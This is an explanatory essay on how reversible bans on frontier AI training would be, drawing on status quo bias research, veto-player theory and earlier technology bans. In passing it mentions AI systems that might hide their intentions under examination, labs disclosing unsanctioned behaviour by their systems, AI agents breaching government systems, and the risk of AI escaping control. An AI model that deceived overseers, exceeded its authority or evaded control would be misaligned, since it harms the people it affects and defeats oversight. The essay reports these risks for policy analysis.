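# How reversible are bans on emerging technologies, including frontier AI training?

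## What a ban on frontier AI training would be, and what it means to reverse one

A ban on frontier AI training would make it illegal to train general AI models beyond a certain size or capability, on the ground that such models could do harm nobody would be able to stop. Legislators in the United States and Britain introduced bills along these lines in 2026. Most of the dispute about them is over whether the danger is real and whether a ban would work. Earlier bans on technologies, from nuclear power to human cloning, have also raised the question of what happens to a ban when the reasons for it weaken. At present, training stays legal if the legislature does nothing. A ban would change that default, because a law normally stays in force until somebody repeals it.

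### Frontier training and why the law counts computation

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. Software feeds the model text, measures the error in its prediction of the next token (a fragment of text), adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Frontier models are the most capable general models at any given time. Companies have reached the frontier largely by using more parameters and more data, and therefore more computation.

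Computation is a practical threshold for a law because developers can calculate it before they train a model. Nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists, which is too late for a law meant to prevent it. A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, sets the threshold for an "advanced" system at 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Amazon's open model Ergo uses 55 billion parameters for each token, according to a company figure quoted in *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026). By the rule of thumb, a model that uses that many parameters per token would reach the threshold after training on about 30 trillion tokens.

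Large training runs also need many high-performance chips, and a state can track chips and stop their export. *Pause For Thought*, a survey of a 2023 debate on pausing AI published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that participants expected governments to enforce a pause this way.

Still, computation is only a proxy for capability. Training methods grow more efficient, so the best model that fits under a fixed threshold gets more capable each year. Chips also get cheaper, so more developers can afford to reach the threshold. Its effect can therefore change considerably without a vote, which is presumably why the House version of the bill would have the head of a new federal department adjust it annually. The bill would separately prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as a system that can surpass human cognitive abilities across most fields or take actions capable of destroying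 or disempowering humanity. That definition is closer to the actual worry but harder to apply. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvement across many abilities becomes unacceptable.

### Bans, moratoria, pauses and de facto bans

People often mean different things by "pausing AI," and participants in the 2023 debate could not agree on a definition. Four terms cover most of these meanings.

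A ban, or prohibition, forbids an activity indefinitely. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence. A moratorium forbids an activity until a stated date or condition. The same bill includes a moratorium under which nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The sponsors call this part a pause, but a pause in the narrower sense is a halt meant to be short, whether a government orders it or a company chooses it. For example, according to Phillips's article, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, wrote at the end of November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining (the long first stage of training) its next model by at least six weeks.

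A de facto ban permits an activity on paper and makes it impossible in practice. The usual example is nuclear power in the United States. Companies may apply to build reactors, yet the country's nuclear capacity has stayed roughly flat since 1990, and critics blame a regulator that kept adding requirements. (Cheap gas and the industry's own cost overruns also played a part, so the label is open to dispute.)

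The differences matter here because each measure ends in a different way. A company can end its own pause at any time. A moratorium with an end date expires automatically, while one with a condition expires only if somebody meets the condition. A ban needs a repeal. A de facto ban is in some ways the most difficult case, since it consists of separate requirements that may each look reasonable, with no single prohibition to repeal.

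### Three senses of "reversible"

Legal reversibility is how easily the body that made a rule, or its successor, can repeal it. Practical reversibility is how easily the activity can resume once the rule is gone. Outcome reversibility is whether anyone can undo the harm done while the rule was in force, or while there was no rule.

Germany's exit from nuclear power shows how much these can differ. The country's last three reactors shut down in April 2023 under its Atomic Energy Act. Parliament could amend that act by ordinary majority, in principle within days. Amending it would not bring back the reactors, which their operators have been dismantling, or the engineers who have retired or changed fields. Building a new fleet and training a workforce to build and run it would plausibly take decades. Nor would an amendment remove the carbon dioxide that coal plants emitted while the reactors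 stood idle. Supporters of the exit can reply that a serious reactor accident would also have been irreversible.

Congress could repeal a statute banning frontier AI training by the same procedure that passed it, but reversing a treaty would involve other governments. How easily training could resume in practice is harder to predict. Chips would keep improving during a halt, and engineers would have other AI work, so training might resume quickly. It could perhaps resume too quickly, since unused computing power (a "compute overhang") could allow a sudden jump in capability. Such a quick restart seems more likely after a short halt than after one long enough for the specialist teams to disperse.

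Both banning a technology and permitting it can do permanent harm. If a ban delays a medical treatment by ten years, lifting the ban cannot bring back the people who died waiting. Permission can also be impossible to undo. Amazon unveiled Ergo as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, and no later law could reliably recall the copies. In the extreme case, a system could escape human control altogether. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, bases its case for prohibition on this risk, arguing that the world has been lucky with nuclear weapons so far but would get no second chance with an AI beyond its control.

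### The argument in four premises

The worry about lasting bans can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. A ban becomes the default and outlasts its reasons.
2. While it lasts, it does harm.
3. That harm can exceed the harm of permitting the technology.
4. Drafting cannot reliably prevent this.

If all four premises hold, someone who thinks a ban is justified today still has a reason to hesitate. The premises do not have to be certain, since a fair chance of a very harmful outcome may be enough. But the argument fails if any of them is false. For example, the prospect of a pointless ban that does no harm is little reason to hesitate, and if the fourth premise is false, the right response is to write a better ban.

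David Manheim questioned Premise 1 in the 2023 debate. He wanted a halt on frontier models until governments had set up a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, and wrote afterwards that he was not convinced a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant. His reply covers the case where everyone can see that the reasons for a ban have gone. It is less helpful when experts are evenly split on whether they have, which is probably the more realistic case for AI.

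Many supporters of a superintelligence ban would object to the premise on different grounds, because they want a ban to persist and do not expect the reasons for it to lapse. ControlAI, the campaign group that drew up the British bill, stated the aim in its draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* as "to achieve and maintain" effective prevention. Other supporters leave more room for reversal. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

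Hardly anyone denies premise 2 outright. Sanders has acknowledged the value of AI in scientific research and healthcare. The dispute is over how large that value is, which leads to premise 3, where people's positions depend mostly on how dangerous they think AI is. Scholz thinks that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course, and on that view almost no loss from delay could outweigh the danger. *Pause For Thought* puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, and the chance that a world without AI would end in mass death or social decay within a century at more than 50 percent. These are one person's guesses, not the output of a model. But *Pause For Thought* also says that short, carefully designed pauses could do a lot of good, so the same person can fear a permanent ban and support a brief halt.

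Legislators can do more about premise 4 than about the other premises, through expiry dates and exit conditions. Whether such clauses work is largely an empirical question.

### Barnett's warning of 2023

Matthew Barnett gave the fullest early statement of this worry as it applies to AI in *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause*, his contribution to the 2023 debate. He defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable expiry date. The restrictions need not last forever. He defined advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work at under $25 for the equivalent of an hour's human thought.

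He judged the probability of such a pause to be between 10 and 50 percent, without deriving it from a model. This is the probability that society ends up with an indefinite pause at all, and it does not directly measure how often a temporary pause would become a lasting one. He set no deadline, so the absence of a ban three years later is not strong evidence against his estimate. His first condition would be hard to check even in hindsight, because it compares the actual date of advanced AI with its date in a world nobody can observe.

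Barnett saw three routes to this result. Governments might write an indefinite pause into law from the start, as many have done with human cloning. They might adopt a temporary pause and keep extending it; he cited Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium, which was supposed to last three months. Or they might regulate so strictly that the rules amounted to a ban, as he thought had happened to American nuclear power.

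Barnett expected that a moratorium on AI would naturally be extended. Suppose it lasts until developers prove their systems safe. Many researchers worry most about a system that hides its intentions even under close examination. Proving safety would then require a breakthrough in reading what goes on inside a model, which Barnett doubted would come within decades. The moratorium would therefore continue even if the systems were safe. He added that governments would be reluctant to lift a long halt for fear of a compute overhang, and that a halt lasting more than a few decades would probably need very intrusive worldwide policing.

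He did not rule out a brief pause, but he was unsure of its merits and suggested other measures, including compulsory liability insurance and licences to deploy powerful systems. Licensing is in slight tension with his third route, since a licence that the regulator never grants is a de facto ban. Manheim was mostly persuaded that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade.

One part of Barnett's essay is now out of date. He argued that the case for catastrophe rested on abstract reasoning with little evidence from real systems, and he was reassured by how well GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seemed to grasp ordinary morality. Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that by November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all disclosed unsanctioned behaviour by their own systems, and AI agents had breached government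 systems in Australia and the United States. These incidents don't prove that catastrophe is likely, but advocates of a ban can now cite them.

His political forecast has proved more accurate. He expected calls for restriction to grow stronger as the systems improved, and they have, including from inside the industry. Amodei's November essay proposed legislation with measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. In the same week, OpenAI's leaders wrote of "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence should outstrip people. But limits that rise as safeguards improve are very different from a permanent prohibition, and TechRadar's article notes the gap between OpenAI's position and Sanders's.

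Barnett's three routes were hypothetical in 2023, but the Sanders–Casar bill has a provision that fits each of them. It would permanently ban superintelligence by law. It would also halt advanced training until a department that does not yet exist was ready. After that halt, developers would still need government authorisation to build advanced models and approval to deploy them, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains. A sufficiently cautious department could therefore keep training halted without any further vote. But the department could also use its powers to let training resume, and the sponsors' stated aim for the halt is to get safety rules written.

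### Where matters stand in December 2026

Neither country has enacted a ban. In the United States, Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the Sanders–Casar bill has not moved since September, but that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and Sanders plans to bring it back in January. The bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, and Trump has dismissed the need for guardrails on AI.

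*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers have backed a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to prohibit superintelligence, and that the British government opposes the bill. Bills from individual members very rarely become law. Prime Minister Andy Burnham is instead seeking a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries in November 2027, based on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

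## Status quo bias: why people keep the rule they have

Status quo bias is a preference for the present state because it is the present state. Premise 1, that a ban becomes the default and outlasts its reasons, is plausible largely because of this bias. If people favour the rule they already have, a ban could survive on weaker arguments than it needed to pass.

Keeping an old rule can also be sensible. The disruption and expense of changing it may outweigh the gain. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord 2006) gives the example of American resistance to the metric system: few people doubt that metric units are better, but switching might not be worth the expense. People also rely on rules. A government that had closed its own AI laboratories because other countries promised to do the same would have a fair complaint if one of those countries started training again. An old rule may also contain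 knowledge. A legislator who does not know why her predecessors banned something may reasonably presume that they had a reason, especially if working it out again would take months. Waiting for better evidence can be worthwhile too. To show bias, a researcher has to show that people favour the present state more than these reasons justify.

### The choice experiments

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) tried to rule out these reasons. They gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions, including how to invest an inheritance. In the neutral version, the student inherited cash and chose between a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the other versions, much of the inheritance was already invested in one of the four, and the student could leave it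 there or move it at insignificant cost. Each student saw only one version.

Municipal bonds attracted 32 percent of students in the neutral version, 47 percent when the great-uncle had already bought them, and 21 percent when he had bought something else. Some of the groups were small (only 19 students inherited municipal bonds). Across the choice questions, the gap between an option's popularity as the status quo and its popularity as an alternative reached even the lenient 10 percent level of significance in only 31 of 54 comparisons. The pooled results were clearer. If N is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version, then on average:

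Share when the option is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N

Share when another option is the status quo = 0.83N

If two options would split the vote evenly when neither is the status quo, making one the status quo raises its share to about 59 percent. The advantage is largest for unpopular options. An option with 10 percent support rises to about 25 percent as the status quo, while one with 90 percent rises only to about 92.

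Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared this to an incumbent's advantage in an election, but only as a metaphor. Applied to a ban with the same caution, the equations imply that it could survive a simple majority vote even if only about 40 percent of people would choose it were it not already in place. If repeal needed 60 percent of the vote, about 28 percent would be enough. The bias matters most when opinion is fairly evenly divided, and a ban that hardly anyone would newly choose would still lose. This partly supports David Manheim's doubt that a policy would stay in place once people agreed it was irrelevant.

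In another question, closer to a regulator's work, students playing a water commissioner divided scarce water between a town and nearby farmers. Those told that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought gave it 153,000 on average. Those told he had given it 300,000 gave it 200,000. A difference of 200,000 in the inherited figure therefore changed the average decision by about 50,000. The computation threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, 10²⁵ operations, could have a similar effect. Even an official who reviewed it honestly every year would probably stay closer to it than someone choosing a threshold for the first time.

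The basic result has held up fairly well. *Revisiting status quo bias* describes a preregistered replication of four of the original scenarios with two groups of American online participants, 311 and 316 people. It found strong support for the bias in three of the four, including one about dividing a budget, so the effect is unlikely to have been a quirk of business students in the 1980s. But these were still hypothetical decisions, and neither set of experiments tested legislators voting on a prohibition.

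Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger in real life, where people have defended their choices in public and may not notice that they could choose again. The second reason seems weak for frontier AI, because companies that stood to make billions from repeal would make sure legislators knew they could lift a ban.

### Health plans and pensions

People show a great deal of inertia in real decisions, but it is harder to tell how much of it is bias. In 1980, 62 percent of Harvard employees with a health plan belonged to Blue Cross/Blue Shield. Over the next six years, several rival plans became available or grew. Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared employees who had enrolled before 1980 with new employees of the same age, who had no existing plan to keep. Among those aged 42 to 51, 43.1 percent of the earlier enrollees belonged to Blue Cross, compared with 22.7 percent of the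 new employees. Fewer than 4 percent of employees changed plan in a typical year.

Some Blue Cross members had a good reason to stay. Blue Cross let patients choose their doctor, and someone who had seen the same doctor for years might well have paid extra to keep her. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan with the same freedom of choice, 466 members of its standard plan moved to it in the first year. They were evidently willing to switch when they could keep their doctors. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggest that the familiar name also helped, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

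The pension evidence for status quo bias is weaker still. Academic staff in a national scheme of about 850,000 people could divide their future contributions between a fund of mostly bonds and loans and a fund of shares, and they could change the split each year for free. Only 28 percent of those surveyed had ever changed it, and only a third thought their original choice had been an informed one. But in most age groups, new members chose nearly the same splits as old members, so there is little sign that the old members were stuck with splits they would not have chosen afresh.

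The same check applies to bans. A ban may have lasted 30 years because there are still good reasons for it. To show bias, we would need reason to think that a legislature without the ban would not pass it today.

### Omission bias and the official who lifts a ban

People often think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it by doing nothing. Omission bias is the tendency to prefer the harm from inaction even when it is greater. The standard example is vaccination, which the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron used in experiments in 1990. Suppose a disease kills 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine prevents the disease but kills 5 in 10,000. A parent who refuses the vaccine because it might kill the child accepts twice the risk of death to avoid being the cause.

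Anticipated regret probably explains part of this. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people regret a bad outcome more when it follows from a new action than from inaction. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's own example, most parents would never leave a sleeping baby alone at home during a 15-minute errand, but many would take the baby in the car, which is arguably about ten times as dangerous. If the baby were harmed, parents who had followed the normal practice of taking the baby with them would feel much less guilty.

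A ban changes which choice counts as doing nothing. While training is legal, an official has to act to ban it, and she can expect blame for lost jobs and delayed medicines. Once training is illegal, keeping the ban requires no action. If an official lifts it and a newly legal system then helps somebody make a biological weapon, journalists will be able to trace the decision to her. If the ban stays, most patients will never know which treatments it delayed, so they won't blame the officials who kept it.

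Reputation can add to the pressure to keep a ban, since a minister who reverses her own policy seems to admit a mistake. Her successor does not have this problem and may even enjoy repealing the ban. But anyone who lifted it would take the blame for an accident that followed.

The law can also change what counts as inaction. If a moratorium expires on a fixed date, officials who want to extend it must act. Bostrom and Ord mention a suggestion that omission bias explains some of the findings attributed to status quo bias. If so, an expiry date could remove part of the advantage of a ban already in force, though people might still be attached to the rule they were used to.

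### How rational voters can reject a change that would help most of them

Economists have also shown that a bad rule can survive without any psychological bias. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) argue that governments often reject reforms that would make their countries richer because voters may know how many people will gain without knowing who.

A vote among 100 people shows how this works. Forty-nine of them know that a reform will give each of them 5. The other 51 know only that 2 of their number will also gain 5, while 49 will lose 1. Each of these 51 people therefore expects to gain:

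(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 = −39/51 ≈ −0.76

They vote no, and the reform fails by 51 votes to 49, even though 51 people would have gained from it and the group as a whole would have been better off by 206. This can happen without anyone miscalculating or being especially afraid of risk.

Fernandez and Rodrik's own example has less lopsided numbers. A reform gives 0.2 each to 60 percent of the population and takes 0.2 each from the other 40 percent. Only 40 percent of the population know in advance that they will gain. The remaining 60 percent don't know how they will fare. A third of them will gain and two thirds will lose, so each expects to lose about 0.067. They oppose the reform and it fails, although a majority of the population would have benefited.

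Uncertainty can also help a bad reform pass. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 70 percent of people lose from a reform, but most voters approve it because they expect a small gain. Once the reform is in force, people discover that they have lost and can vote to repeal it. But when voters reject a good reform, nobody finds out who would have gained, so people have no reason to vote differently next time. Fernandez and Rodrik attribute the status quo bias to this difference.

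They thought this could explain the history of trade liberalisation in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey. In each country, an authoritarian government opened the economy against the wishes of business, which later became the new policy's strongest defender. This history fits the model, but four cases are too few to rule out other explanations.

Suppose a ban on frontier AI training is in force, the danger has passed, and repeal would make most people better off. Chip makers and AI engineers know they would gain. Accountants and translators do not know whether more capable AI would raise their pay or replace them. If they expect to lose on average, they may vote to keep the ban, even though enough of them would gain to give the winners a majority. While the ban lasts, they cannot find out who would gain unless they can watch a country that allows training. The government could promise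 to compensate the losers, but Fernandez and Rodrik point out that once the winners are a majority, they would have a reason to break that promise.

Ciccone (2001), in a reply also titled *Resistance to Reform*, showed that the bias is less general than this suggests, because it depends on who is uncertain. If the 49 sure winners in the vote among 100 people were as unsure as everybody else, each voter would expect to gain 2.06 and the reform would pass unanimously. Ciccone also noted that once a reform is in place, workers move into the industries that benefit and then vote to protect them, even if they would have opposed the reform at the outset. Lifting a ban on training could similarly create thousands of jobs whose holders would oppose a new ban.

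A more basic problem with applying the model to AI is that Fernandez and Rodrik assume everybody knows the total effect of the reform and is unsure only about their own share. People who disagree about frontier AI mostly disagree about the total effect, including whether it would be catastrophic. The model therefore doesn't explain the choice of a voter who keeps the ban because she fears that everyone could die. It also assumes that voters can undo a mistaken reform at the next vote, which they could not do if a dangerous system had escaped control in the meantime. A mistaken repeal would then be harder to correct than a mistaken ban, the reverse of what Fernandez and Rodrik found for trade.

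### The reversal test

Even if status quo bias is common, a particular supporter of a ban may not have it. Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to check, using the example of people who think a safe method of raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. Such people should consider whether slightly lowering everyone's intelligence would be good. If they reject this too, they are claiming that the present level is a local optimum, where small moves in either direction make things worse. Few points on a scale are like that, so it would be a surprising coincidence if we happened to be at one. If they can't explain why we would be, they should suspect themselves of status quo bias.

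Suppose the 10²⁵ threshold has become law and a senator opposes raising it to 10²⁶. To apply the test, we ask whether she would lower it to 10²⁴. If she would not, she needs a reason to think 10²⁵ is about right. She may have one, such as evidence that models become dangerous just above that size. A senator who would gladly lower the threshold passes the test without needing such a reason, and many supporters of a ban would presumably be glad to lower it.

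Opponents of a ban face the same test today. If they reject any slowing of frontier development but also think it unwise for the government to speed it up with subsidies, they should explain why the present pace is the right one.

Defenders of the status quo can often reply by pointing to the burdens or risks of changing it. Bostrom and Ord devised the double reversal test to take these into account. In their story, a chemical poisons the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists offer a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems clear that people should take it. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. If so, higher intelligence must be acceptable even with its risks and the burden of adjusting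 to it, and there is a strong initial case for having used the therapy even without the poison.

For a training ban, the story could go like this:

1. A legislator thinks that both a looser and a tighter limit would do harm.
2. An earthquake destroys several chip factories and slows down the AI research that the law still allows. She agrees to raise the threshold to restore the earlier pace.
3. The factories reopen. With the higher threshold still in force, research will now go faster than it did before the earthquake.
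4. She has to decide whether to lower the threshold again.

If she would leave the threshold alone, she has accepted the faster pace and has some reason to support a higher threshold even without an earthquake. If she would lower it, her preference for the original limit passes the test. To test someone who opposes any limit today, the story would start with a breakthrough that speeds up research and a cap that offsets the speedup.

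The poisoning story works as a test for bias because nothing else changes between the two decisions. In the AI version, safety methods might improve while the factories are closed. The legislator could then keep the higher threshold because of what she had learned, and we couldn't infer from that choice whether she was biased before.

The test needs a continuous scale, but it doesn't assume that the scale has only one best point, as another objection claims. There can be several local optima as long as they are rare. A limit on computation fits this reasonably well, but a ban on superintelligence fits it badly because the law either allows such a system or forbids it. Even with a limit on computation, the danger could rise steeply at some point, and the best threshold would then lie just below that point. Lifting a ban entirely would also be a very large change, and Bostrom and Ord concede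 that the test is less informative about large changes because a wide range is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one.

Finally, the test covers only consequences, so it is of little use to someone who thinks companies have no right to impose any risk of extinction on other people.

### Which way the bias points before there is a ban

Frontier training is legal today, so the bias currently favours letting it continue. Past spending may strengthen that bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite the investigation of the Teton Dam disaster, which found that the US Bureau of Reclamation had never stopped building a dam once it had started, even when safety flaws were found during construction. AI companies and their investors have data centres to pay for, and governments have planned around the growth they expect. The objection that a ban might outlast its reasons therefore also applies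 to the absence of a ban.

People's preferences can also change with their circumstances. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of customers with reliable service and 58 percent of those with unreliable service chose to keep what they had. Fewer than 6 percent of each group wanted what the other group had. Bias may not fully explain this, since some customers may have adapted their homes to their service. Still, it suggests that a ban on frontier AI training could seem as normal within a few years as allowing it does now.

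In one respect, status quo bias would probably protect a ban on AI training more than it protects the present freedom to train. The status quo can mean the present state of the world, or it can mean whatever happens if nobody intervenes. While training is legal, these differ, because if legislators do nothing, AI systems keep changing and so do the jobs that depend on them. Someone who likes her life as it is might well want a ban. Under an effective ban, doing nothing would keep both the law and the technology roughly where they were, so people attached to either would have a reason to keep the ban.

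Evidence that a training ban was wrong could also be harder to find than evidence that allowing training was wrong. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite a 1977 review of 29 large social programmes. Most evaluations of these programmes could not establish whether the benefits exceeded the costs, but policymakers tended to regard the programmes as successes anyway. A training ban would be even harder to evaluate, because years without a catastrophe could mean either that the ban had prevented one or that there had been none to prevent. While training is legal, by contrast, accidents and unsanctioned behaviour give legislators some evidence that allowing it may be wrong.

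## How legislatures, agencies and treaties keep a rule in force

A rule can outlast its support even if nobody has status quo bias, because many political systems require more agreement to change a law than to leave it alone. A veto player is a person or body that must consent before a rule can change. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart. But if two parties already have to agree, adding a third whose views lie between theirs makes change no harder, since it will accept any change that suits them both.

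Britain has few veto players, so a government with a reliable majority in the House of Commons can pass or repeal almost any law. The House of Lords can usually delay a bill by only about a year. One government could therefore ban superintelligence and the next could repeal the ban. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must normally all agree to pass or repeal a law, and the Senate's own rules make this harder.

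### The gridlock interval

Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes (Mesa, 2026, *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*). This lets 41 senators block a bill that the majority supports, a tactic known as the filibuster. Repealing a law also takes a bill, so the same threshold applies.

Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident, and a 100-seat chamber with this rule passes a ban on frontier AI training by 62 votes to 38. Five years later, safety methods have improved and only 45 members still support the ban. The other 55 vote for repeal, but they need 60 votes, so the repeal fails. The ban would survive until its support fell to 40.

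If the accident had never happened and 55 members favoured a ban anyway, they would also be five votes short, and no ban would pass. Whenever support is between 41 and 59, the chamber will keep an existing ban but won't pass a new one. Within that range, the law depends more on past events than on members' current views. This protects existing law, which at present allows AI training.

A presidential veto widens the range of Senate support in which neither side can change the law, because overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If all senators voted, passing a ban over a hostile president's veto would take 67 of them. If a later president favoured the ban and vetoed its repeal, opponents could lift it only once its support in the Senate had fallen to 33.

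Krehbiel argued in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) that the decisive legislator is the one whose vote ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one who completes a simple majority. His model places all legislators on a single line, which Nyhan (2010) describes as running from liberal to conservative. For AI, the line could run from senator 1, who wants no limit on training, to senator 100, who wants to ban it entirely. Changing the law in either direction takes 60 votes, so tightening it requires senator 41's vote and loosening it requires senator 60's. If senator 41 would set the computation threshold at 10²⁷ operations and senator 60 would set it at 10²⁵, any threshold between those figures, a range called the gridlock interval, will stay where it is.

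A rule outside the interval can change. If Congress had banned all training above 10²³ operations and even senator 60 came to think this too strict, at least 60 senators would vote to loosen it. Lecture slides on the model from MIT OpenCourseWare list among its main lessons that a moderate status quo is hard to move. A very strict ban could therefore be less durable than a moderate limit. The chamber that voted 55 to 45 had only two choices, but real opponents of a ban could propose a higher threshold and might win over the five members they needed.

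The evidence for Krehbiel's model is mixed. Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, note that earlier researchers found little support for its main prediction, that Congress passes fewer laws when the gridlock interval is wider. They separated landmark laws that divide legislators by ideology from those that do not. When the interval was wider, Congress passed fewer ideological laws, as Krehbiel predicted, but more non-ideological ones. If a training ban becomes one more issue on which the parties divide, the model should be a fair guide to its prospects. If members of both parties come to fear AI, or later stop fearing it, the law could change more easily than the model implies.

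Gridlock can also end suddenly when one person leaves office. The MIT slides use family leave as an example. President George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992, and Bill Clinton signed one within weeks of taking office in 1993.

For now, these rules hinder supporters of a ban. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats from January (Shutt and Figueroa, *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*). If every Democrat voted for the Sanders–Casar bill, it would still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto by President Trump, who can veto bills until January 2029.

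The 60-vote rule is fairly easy to change, since a simple majority of senators can set a new precedent. Shutt and Figueroa report that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, expects his colleagues to debate changes soon but has not committed to any. Abolishing the filibuster would make a ban easier both to pass and to repeal. Mesa describes a proposal from Senators Jeff Merkley and Steve Daines that would keep the 60-vote rule but let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority.

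### Rules that create their own defenders

A rule can also change who supports it. In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris (1995) theorize that people adapt to a policy that benefits them and then have more to lose, so they will pay more to keep it than they would have paid to get it.

Suppose a tariff would be worth 10 a year to a steel company and would cost its customers 15. If each side lobbies in proportion to its stake, the customers win and there is no tariff. But if the government imposes one anyway, perhaps during a war, the company may build a plant that would be worthless without it. If the tariff is then worth 25 a year to the company, it can outspend its customers whenever they ask for repeal. Coate and Morris showed that this process can produce a series of policies that leaves some people worse off, and nobody better off, than another available series would.

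They also used the theory to explain why conditions attached to foreign aid or loans might have permanent effects. A government may adopt a policy to get the money, and by the time the money stops, the policy has its own defenders. Similarly, a country that banned frontier AI training to satisfy a powerful ally might keep the ban after the ally changed its mind.

The theory also helps explain why bans fail to pass. Coate and Morris (1999) argue in the later version, *Policy persistence*, that voters may reject a temporarily useful policy because they expect it to persist. A legislator who would welcome a two-year moratorium on frontier training could vote against it for this reason. If so, even a short pause becomes harder to pass as Barnett's warning about indefinite pauses becomes more convincing.

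The economist Bruce Yandle described a related pattern in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable reason to support them too. Bootleggers had a financial interest in keeping the laws because they shut down legal competitors for the day. Yandle thought that rules with both kinds of supporter were especially durable. Support from people who profit from a rule is not evidence against it, since the moral argument for the rule may still be sound.

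A ban on frontier AI training would have some obvious potential "bootleggers", groups that would support it because they gain from it. The company with the best existing model would no longer have to worry about a rival training a better one, and it would save the billions it now spends on training. Workers whose jobs a more capable system might replace would have reason to defend the ban, and unions could organise them. The agency enforcing the ban would also have reason to defend it, as would the auditors and inspectors it paid. Legislators would probably ask that agency whether the ban was still necessary, and its staff would know more about the question than almost anyone else, but their jobs would depend on the answer.

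It is unclear whether AI companies would want to keep a ban in place. Their investors have paid for growth, and a company that expects to beat its competitors has little reason to want development stopped. Since the Sanders–Casar moratorium also covers fine-tuning, the leading model would gradually lose some of its value. Coate and Morris's theory suggests that such a company might oppose a ban today and defend it ten years later, after rebuilding its business around the models it already had.

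Chip makers, data-centre builders and laboratories that had fallen behind would lobby to repeal a training ban. So might hospitals and drug companies that expected better models to help them, and military officials worried about rivals abroad. Several of these groups are rich and well organised, unlike the millions of shoppers who each pay a small part of the cost of a tariff. But some of them could adapt and care less about repeal. Chip makers, for example, could sell more chips for running existing models.

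### What regulators get blamed for

Regulators who approve products one at a time, as the department in the Sanders–Casar bill would, face the same unequal blame that discourages officials from lifting a ban. Reporters can find patients an approved drug injured, but rarely those a rejected drug would have saved. Regulators therefore have a personal reason to be more cautious than patients would want.

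Economists have argued about the size of this effect at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for half a century. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs reaching the market fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman blamed the law for the fall and found little sign that it had kept out mainly bad drugs. He estimated that consumers' net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

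Critics questioned both steps. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, so the law could not have caused all of the decline. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs less strictly. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Stricter American regulation could therefore account for roughly a doubling in the research cost of each new drug, which is still a large effect.

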